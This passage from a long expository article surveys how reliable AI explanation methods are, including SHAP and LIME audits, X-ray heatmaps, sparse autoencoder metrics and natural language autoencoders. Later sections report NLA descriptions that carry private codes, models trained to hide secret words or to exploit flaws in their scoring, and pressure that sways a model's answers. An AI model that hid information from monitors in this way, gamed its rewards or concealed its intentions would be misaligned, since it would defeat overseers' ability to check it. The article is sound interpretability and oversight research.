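apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For XGBoost, a popular model made of many decision trees, the average came out at about 0.62 whether they removed 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 of the 83 features. SHAP and LIME gave almost identical figures.

Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that the metric no longer distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, and they attribute this to an overconfident model. They may be right, but the line could also be flat because the SHAP and LIME explanations were correct. By the formula, 0.62 means that the output changed by 38 per cent of its original value. If XGBoost relied on only two or three features, and both methods ranked those at the top, then removing them would cause the whole change and removing 79 more would add nothing.

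Removing three features at random, as a control, would help to decide between these accounts. If the score is again 0.62, the ranking makes no difference and the test is useless for this model. If it stays near 1, the explanations have identified the features that matter. The audit has no such control, so it does not show whether the explanations of XGBoost are true or false. It does count against SHAP that in some cases it gave every feature a score of zero, which made its "top three" arbitrary.

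A more basic problem with the audit is that its fidelity formula contradicts its text. Ralinirina and colleagues write that a fidelity near 1 means the top features noticeably shift the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing those features changes nothing. This reverses some of their findings. For a neural network, removing LIME's top three features gave 0.984, which they take as proof that those features are important, but it means the output moved by less than 2 per cent. Removing SHAP's top three gave 0.839 and moved the output by 16 per cent, so SHAP did better by this test, although their combined "Trust Score" puts LIME ahead.

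Stability, the other half of the Trust Score, can also be high for an empty explanation. When SHAP returned only zeros, the audit added the same tiny number to each, which turned them into equal shares. If those shares remain equal under noise, the explanation counts as perfectly stable. Consistent with this, SHAP on XGBoost received the highest stability score in the audit, 0.978.

### Heatmaps on wrong diagnoses

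Hospitals considering an AI system for X-rays often look at heatmaps to see whether it uses the right part of the image. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined how useful this check is in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They used integrated gradients to produce 1,528 heatmaps for three classifiers, on a public dataset in which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormal findings.

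When a classifier reported a disease the patient did not have and the image showed some other abnormality, the heatmaps put more weight on the abnormal regions than chance would predict, by a pooled 9.8 per cent. A reviewer who saw a real lesion highlighted might take the false diagnosis to be sound. In about half of the findings that one classifier missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart, the heatmap still highlighted the right area. Even on correct diagnoses, the heatmaps overlapped poorly with the boxes, with a best average of 0.153 on a measure of how much of the heatmap's weight lies inside them.

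These heatmaps may be accurate about the model, since the classifier may have used the lesion and given it the wrong name. By the definition used so far, they are still misleading explanations, because they contain no information about whether the classifier interpreted the region correctly, which is what the reviewer wants to know. The evidence comes from one dataset, and the procedure left out three clinically important findings, including collapsed lung, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

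A heatmap's overlap with a box drawn by a doctor measures plausibility, which people easily mistake for fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for medical devices proposed by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes the two. It also shows that heatmaps for synthetic mammograms shift when the radiation dose changes or the image rotates, while the model's accuracy stays about the same. These shifts are a warning that the heatmaps may be unstable, although a model can change how it reaches an answer without losing accuracy.

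### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. They kept a network's architecture, replaced its learned weights with random numbers, and ran the explanation methods again. Some heatmaps still looked plausible. If a method outlines the bird in a photograph whether or not the network can recognise birds, the outline is evidence about the photograph rather than the network.

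A *null baseline* applies the same explanation method where there is nothing to find. A common version measures the correlation between heatmaps from the trained model and a randomized one, which should be close to zero. In the chest X-ray study, the correlation was 0.512 for one classifier, which Zain and colleagues count as a marginal failure, and 0.263 and −0.164 for the other two. All three tests used the same method and images, so a method that passes on one model may fail on another.

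Passing this test is weak evidence. The ranking network of Møller and colleagues scored 0.051, which is very good, but its input is the classifier's internal activations. Scrambling the classifier scrambles that input, so the heatmap would change no matter what it was based on. Møller and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) names the problem after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a thousand tests on pure noise yield about fifty false positives.

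Méloux and colleagues reproduced this with BERT, a language model, after randomizing all its weights. They gave it 300 film reviews and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many passed the 5 per cent threshold, though the standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A random network scrambles the words it receives but doesn't destroy them, so its activations still contain information about sentiment. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the sentiment.

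### How researchers train, label and score a sparse autoencoder

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which start from activations. In outline, an SAE has an encoder that turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature values $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of the few directions whose features are active. Training minimizes

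$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes having many active features. Newer designs drop the second term and simply keep a fixed number of features. In a typical experiment, the activation has 2,304 numbers, the dictionary has 73,728 features, and about 160 of them are active at a time.

This objective does not directly reward meaningful features. Researchers hope that a network stores concepts as directions and uses few of them at once, so that the sparse description with the lowest loss will also be the meaningful one.

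A language model usually labels the features afterwards. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the model reads up to 15 text passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model then receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses whether each passage activates it. The *interpretability score* is the share of correct guesses, with 0.5 as chance.

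Researchers commonly report three other scores. *Explained variance* measures the quality of the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. *Sparse probing* picks the one feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well that feature classifies new reviews. *Causal editing* copies selected feature values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

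### Autoencoders on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, SAEs from the trained and random models had similar interpretability scores and reconstruction quality. The differences were smaller in larger models.

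In another control, every occurrence of a word entered the model as fresh random noise, and the interpretability score fell to about chance. This suggests that the score depends on words having consistent input vectors. A random network with ordinary inputs still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, and the SAE can pick this up. In such a network, a feature labelled "the word *river*" may get an excellent score, and the label would be true.

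Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while those in trained networks responded to more words in the later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. An average interpretability score can miss this difference.

The label can correctly describe when the feature is active, but the score doesn't measure whether the model learned the concept or uses it in its reasoning.

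### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network, but first they ran an experiment on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with exactly 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so the settings were about as favourable as possible.

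When every true feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. A feature counted as found if the cosine between its true and learned directions exceeded 0.8, and one of the three designs found only 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features, while the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common. A sparse autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance without learning most of the true features.

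The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its directions only while their cosine similarity with the starting directions stays at 0.8 or above. A *frozen encoder* keeps random weights for deciding when each feature is active, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder. If the usual scores measured successful learning, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the restricted versions.

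The headline comparison is close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures take the best baseline for each score, and it is not always the same one. For one design, on a middle layer of Google's model Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
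|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE throughout. In 30 comparisons across two designs and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong a word, although the margins are small enough to reflect poorly on the trained SAE.

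The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can have the form $0.8\,r+0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can set $u$ freely, so the decoder direction can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but reaching 0.6 already takes a great deal of learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves much less room for learning, and the scores for probing (0.64) and editing (0.68) fell only a little, so the objection weakens their result but does not overturn it.

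The interpretability figure also needs caution, because labels describe when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version's encoder learns freely. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for labels, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns yield some features that a language model can describe, but far fewer.

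The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5 (0 for the first and 1 for the second). On the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, every version of the autoencoder, including the trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. The edits hardly worked with any of them, so the similar scores are weak evidence about whether trained features are better than random ones.

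### Scores that do separate trained from random

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a random network on a one-billion-parameter model, using *SAEBench*, their collection of eight tests for autoencoders. The interpretability score again barely differed between the trained and random networks. Tests that use human labels distinguished the two better. Sparse probing and spurious correlation removal both clearly favoured the trained network.

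One test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it confuses profession with gender. The tester switches off the SAE features most connected with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at telling professors from nurses when both groups include men and women. The classifier improves only if the SAE keeps gender and profession in separate features.

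Some of this difference comes from the networks rather than their autoencoders. A probe with access to the whole activation was right 94 per cent of the time on the trained network and 84 per cent on the random one, so there was more to find in the trained network. The random network scored higher on another supervised test, in which switching off the features for one category should lower accuracy only for that category. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they designed the tests to compare SAEs on the same model.

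The result also does not contradict Korznikov and colleagues, because the two comparisons test different things. Comparing with a random network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned, which sparse probing measures well. Sparse probing is a poor measure of what the autoencoder learned, which is tested by comparing with a partly random autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the best single number in the raw activation, with no SAE, reaches 0.65 on the Gemma layer in the table above. Over that baseline, the trained SAE gains 0.07 and the frozen decoder 0.04, so a random dictionary provides more than half of the benefit.

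In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) proposed scores for SAEs on image models, using human annotations throughout. One dataset has photographs of birds with labels such as "striped belly". For each label, they searched for up to three SAE features that together are active on the photographs with that label, and measured how closely the features matched the label. This shows only a correlation, so they also used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, and people removed the failed edits. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on (+1) and those matched to "solid" should switch off (−1). The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so a perfect score is 2.

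The score on edited pairs fell to almost zero with an untrained autoencoder or random activations, and the agreement with annotations also dropped clearly. Three established metrics did not reliably pass this check, and one of them gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. For the TopK design on birds, larger dictionaries agreed better with the annotations but responded worse to the edits, which suggests that some of the extra matches were coincidences.

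This is the best evidence so far that a useful test is possible. The test is easier than the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, though, because an untrained autoencoder is a much weaker baseline than one with a frozen decoder. Nobody has yet reported how partly trained baselines do on the new scores. The scores also cover only annotated concepts, and people often use SAEs to look for things they had not thought of.

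### Are the features at fault, or the scores?

These results are stronger evidence against the interpretability scores than against the features themselves. If a random network or a half-random dictionary scores nearly as high as its fully trained counterpart, a high score cannot show that the features are real, even if they are. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

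In artificial data, where the correct features were known, most SAE designs got most features wrong. Karvonen and colleagues describe one defect, *feature absorption*, that can mislead people in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal" would have to activate both for each pig. Because SAEs are trained to activate few features, an SAE may instead learn one feature for "pig" and one for "mammal, except pigs". In their example, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" activates on 95 per cent of words that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5 per cent.

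A language model would label this feature "words starting with S", and the label would score highly because a test on 100 passages would contain few of the exceptions. A researcher who later sees that the feature is inactive will conclude that the word doesn't start with S. An error here would do little harm, but if the label were "intends to deceive" and the researcher were checking a model before release, the 5 per cent of cases the feature misses could be the ones that matter.

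### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues think that fixing one method at a time will not be enough. They propose that researchers treat every explanation as an estimate, like a poll's estimate of an election result. Researchers would then state what they are estimating, how uncertain the estimate is, and which alternatives the data rule out.

Their framework has three ingredients: a set of questions about the model, with weights $\mu$ for how much each matters; a class of permitted explanations; and a measure of error $D$. The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

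$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D(\text{model's answer to }q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ implies})\bigr]$$

Suppose people are asked what the loan rule would decide at incomes spread evenly from 25,000 to 35,000. Someone who relies on the zero gradient at 29,900 will always predict a refusal and be wrong half the time, while someone who was told the threshold will always be right. If the questions only cover incomes within one unit of 29,900, neither will make any errors. The framework therefore quantifies the earlier contrast between the applicant's question and the engineer's.

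Often several incompatible explanations have the same lowest error, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*. The two loan models with identical SHAP scores were a small example. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two sources of this problem in neural networks. Sometimes the data are too limited to choose between explanations, and allowing fewer explanations helps. At other times the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so switching one off changes nothing because another takes over. Researchers then have to test the network with more targeted interventions. If neither remedy works, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

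The practical part of the proposal requires little work. A researcher runs the same method on, say, 20 randomized versions of the network. The real network would beat all 20 by luck only 1 time in 21, just under 5 per cent. Instead of randomizing the whole network, the researcher can scramble a single block, shuffle the labels, or use a half-trained copy, and each of these tests a different claim. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank considerably. The Madagascar audit needed only a random ranking for comparison.

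Méloux and colleagues respond to the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. They argue that most fixes so far have been statistical remedies, invented separately for each method. That seems right about null baselines. It is less clear that their framework will settle many disputes, since researchers can still choose questions on which their favourite explanation does well, as long as they say which questions they chose.

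Méloux and colleagues do not intend the framework for exploratory work, which produces hypotheses without testing them, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation. The framework also requires a system that one can model causally with a fixed distribution of inputs. If a bank's applicants change during a recession, that distribution is not fixed, and a fidelity estimate from before the recession may no longer hold for current applicants.

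## Audits of explanations that describe activations in words

The label on a sparse autoencoder's feature stays the same across inputs, so researchers can test it on a hundred passages at once. An activation verbalizer writes a new description for every activation, and each description contains several claims, so an audit has to check the claims one by one. This is slow but feasible, because many of the claims are about the text that the target model (the model under study) was reading, and anyone can compare them with that text.

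### Activation oracles

In 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about a target model's activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the software adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers. Some ask about an instruction the target received, such as to act like a pirate, and others are yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive. A third task needs no labels because the oracle only predicts the words just before or after the position in the text that the activation came from.

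Oracles trained this way matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, based on the game Taboo, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which was trained only on the original model, then has to name the word.

Anthropic's main reservation is that oracles may be too expressive. A target model might represent several details about a user without representing that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those details, and its reader would wrongly attribute that inference to the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an oracle can use the question to construct a false answer. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced an unrelated story about brand names being memorable.

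In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai describes an oracle that had to judge whether the target was being tested. The oracle cited the "structured format and specific layer mention", which were features of its own prompt. Released oracles with broader training did not make this mistake.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns to write

Question-and-answer training covers only facts about activations that researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid labels by grading each description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

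The verbalizer $V$ is a full copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ inserted where the vector for one word would normally go. It then generates a text $z$ of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor $R$ is another copy of the target model, cut off at the layer $h$ came from. It takes $z$ as input, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of $h$.

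Plain copies train badly because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. The team therefore gave both copies a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases.

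Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward the closer the reconstruction comes, while the reconstructor trains by ordinary regression on the same texts. Together they minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and the team reports the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\bigl[\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2\bigr],\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

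Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, and FVE uses the same scale as the explained variance of a sparse autoencoder. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its warm-start style. Both safeguards seem necessary. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even though the FVE was rising.

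### Why the loss does not require truth

This loss does not measure whether the description is accurate. A verbalizer could write "market" whenever the activation represents a forest, and "forest" whenever it represents a market. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will reconstruct every activation exactly as it would from correct descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the general proof. Let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts into other texts. Apply it to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

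$$(R\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ V)=R\circ V$$

The reconstructions are the same, and so is every score based on them, but someone who takes the words at face value now reads different claims. So no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader learns anything true. The proof doesn't rule out that, among the NLAs people actually train, those that reconstruct better also tend to give truer explanations.

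False details can also survive training without any such exchange of meanings. A false detail that the reconstructor ignores only takes up space. Others may even improve the reconstruction. A description is limited to about 500 tokens, and the name of a Korean king conveys a country, a period and a kind of text in one or two words. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty could therefore make the reconstruction more accurate than naming no king.

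*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. A passport number, for example, identifies its holder without describing them. On this view, the warm start and the style penalty keep the text in fluent English, but neither checks whether it is true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an experiment in which two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reconstructed activations about equally well, but one produced far fewer plausible claims. Researchers gave that NLA a warm start on deliberately implausible summaries and the other a warm start on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the first had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68 and the second 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the second's.

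### Reliable themes and unreliable details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for false claims in the descriptions their own method produced. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and compare them with the text. Many were *confabulations*, specific claims that are false but fit the text's theme. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage did not mention.

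The NLAs made false claims about the text at a rate the team calls substantial, and this rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims about the theme of a passage were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

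They advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and confirming anything important by another method, as they did when they used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring activations are often similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a systematic error would also recur.

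These findings concern only claims about the input, whereas safety researchers mostly want to know what the model is planning or suspects. Bai checked related claims about what the model will write next. A language model extracted predictions from NLA descriptions of story prompts and discarded those that merely restated the prompt. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8 per cent matched the stories. This figure is hard to judge because someone who had read only the prompt could also predict a good deal about the story.

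Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer causal evidence for claims about plans. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse, passed both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model gave more odd numbers, as the user had asked.

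*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker reading of the second test. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers were penalized. This seems right, and it applies to the rabbit as well. The edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that affect the model. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original words were accurate, because the same edit to a handwritten description might have worked equally well. The team's control for the second test, a random vector, does not rule that out.

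### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A language model rewrites the description $z$ so that one claim becomes false, or false in a different way, and everything else stays the same. The reconstructor reads both versions, and the audit records the drop in its score:

$$\Delta\tilde r=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z\text{ with one claim flipped})$$

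The score $\tilde r$ measures the similarity between the rebuilt and real activations, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim is *grounded* if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions generated by a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1 per cent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2 per cent at 0.02.

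The 2 per cent is the share of claims that are grounded, meaning that the reconstructor relies on them, whether or not they are true. Dingeto calls the figure a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control using topics known to be in the activations, it detected the topic only 28 per cent of the time.

Measured grounding also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The first language model Dingeto tried often rewrote neighbouring material along with the claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model used for the reported figures made valid edits 99.3 per cent of the time.

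Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction depends on the description's general meaning rather than its specific claims. Paraphrasing the whole description kept 89 per cent of the score, while masking its content words left only 4 per cent. Probes on the same activations recovered the gist of the text about three times as accurately as specific facts. Much of the detail is probably not in the activation, because a language model can retrieve a name from earlier words when needed and does not have to keep it in every activation. The verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries to write specific sentences, so it supplies a name whether or not the activation contains one.

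*Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, appears to contradict this. In an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model, about 90 per cent of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. But replacing all of them at once with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, whereas rewriting the topic and style while keeping these specifics lowered it by only 0.072.

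The two results are compatible if the details are redundant. A description that mentions both Bing Maps and Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, still points to Microsoft after one of them changes, but not after both do. Changing any single detail can therefore have little effect on the reconstruction, even though it depends heavily on the whole set. The studies also used different models and different edits, so redundancy may not fully explain the difference.

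The post then tests a simple repair, which adds a reward for naming things that appear in the input. Over 800 further training steps, the share of named items that appeared in the input rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. This is good evidence that the original loss did not favor true details over false ones. The repair is narrow, because the reward checks only for exact matches with the input, which the reader already has. A verbalizer could earn the reward by quoting the text more often and still be wrong about what the model was doing with that text.

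### Private codes

The exchange of "forest" and "market" occurred in an experiment by Dingeto, who trained small models on artificial stories. The stories were made from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the correct description of every story was known. The activation came from a point after the first three slots and before the last two. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror and later painted and found a shell, and this description scored 0.94.

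| Word in the description | True value | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. Dingeto calls such words *private codes*. "Paint" is the most revealing of them because the model's input had not yet mentioned any activity, so the pair was apparently using the slot to carry other information.

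Codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To check whether they were private to the pair of models that produced them, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor without the first pair's texts. With the second reconstructor, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in their own NLAs and found little sign of any. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But these tests can detect only codes that depend on the exact wording. A code in which "market" stands for forest would survive translation if the reconstructor processes the French *marché* the same way as "market".

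An outside reconstructor is therefore the better test, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* applies one to two released natural language autoencoders (NLAs). For Qwen's NLA, a reconstructor from another model family recovered activations from the descriptions as well as the NLA's own reconstructor did. For the NLA of Google's Gemma-3-12B, its own reconstructor did better in some conditions, which suggests that the descriptions rely partly on a private code. Such codes may be uncommon in released NLAs, or at least weaker than in the artificial stories.

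### Telling a true account from a near miss

The same paper tests descriptions on a task similar to a human overseer's. For each of about 190 real conversations, split between the two models, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, then made false versions by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A reader given the NLA's description had to rank the true account above eight alternatives. On the scoring scale, 0 is the result for a reader given the description of a different conversation, and 100 per cent is a perfect ranking.

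Automated readers of the Qwen activations and descriptions scored 58 to 74 per cent at picking out the true account of a conversation when the wrong options were accounts of other conversations. When the wrong options were edited versions of the true account, a language model reading the description scored 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma. It scored 92 to 100 per cent when it read the transcript instead. It scored 19 per cent when it read an activation oracle's answer, but the oracle was asked only one general question and never saw the options.

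Anyone with the transcript can find out what a conversation was about without an NLA, and the paper treats identifying the topic as the easy case. If an NLA's description can't support a choice between "trademark" and "copyright", there is little reason to rely on its finer claims about the model's intentions, which nobody can look up.

### Whose knowledge a verbalizer reports

Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from a sentence about the United States and correctly answers that the currency is the dollar. The target model may have represented the dollar, or the activation may have contained only "United States" and the verbalizer may have supplied the dollar from its own training.

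Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these possibilities. Their study first appeared in 2025, before NLAs, and covers two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions, much like an activation oracle. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the verbalizer the original text and the question, with no activations. Across six kinds of factual question, the baseline averaged 0.64 with Llama 3, the same as LIT and well above Patchscopes at 0.38. With Ministral, it scored higher than both. A good result on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has learned anything about the target's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full input would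 probably do well on their own evaluations, which they use only to compare NLAs with one another.

Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target on their biographies. The target learned the facts, but neither LIT nor Patchscopes answered any questions about these people correctly. In the reverse experiment, they trained the verbalizer on the invented people but not the target. The target's activations could not contain the answers, so an accurate verbalizer should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. The correct answers could only have come from the verbalizer, though luck accounts for some of them because each question had at most ten possible answers.

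An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, which makes it harder to tell whether a description comes from the target's activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, partly through documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Agents with an NLA found the cause even without access to the training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder did not do reliably. But the verbalizer had inherited whatever the model learned from the documents. When a recipe contained unexpected chocolate, one of the trained quirks, the verbalizer might have drawn on that knowledge to describe the quirk even if the target's activation did not encode it. This matters little to an auditor who only wants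 the cause, but it matters a lot to anyone who reads the description as a record of what the activation encoded at that moment.

The Taboo game provides better evidence that NLAs read something from the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to twelve models fine-tuned to conceal the words "moon", "ship" or "snow", using verbalizers trained only on the original models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The verbalizers can't have learned the secret in training, but they might have worked it out from hints in the conversation.

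In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of their models. Subtraction should remove much of what the two models share, including the hints if both read the same text, so the verbalizer is less likely to have guessed the word.

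### Whether an influence changed the answer

An overseer often wants to know whether a model agreed with a user because of what the user said. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked a model each question twice, once plainly and once with pressure, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the answer changed in the direction of the pressure. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations to predict the direction of the pressure, the answer, and whether the pressure had swayed the model.

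The scores are AUC values, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On survey questions, the descriptions revealed the answer almost perfectly (at least 0.98) and the direction of the pressure well (0.81 or more, where Sood could measure it). They revealed very little about whether the model was swayed:

| Source of the prediction that the model was swayed | Stated preference | "Most people chose C" |
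|---|---|---|
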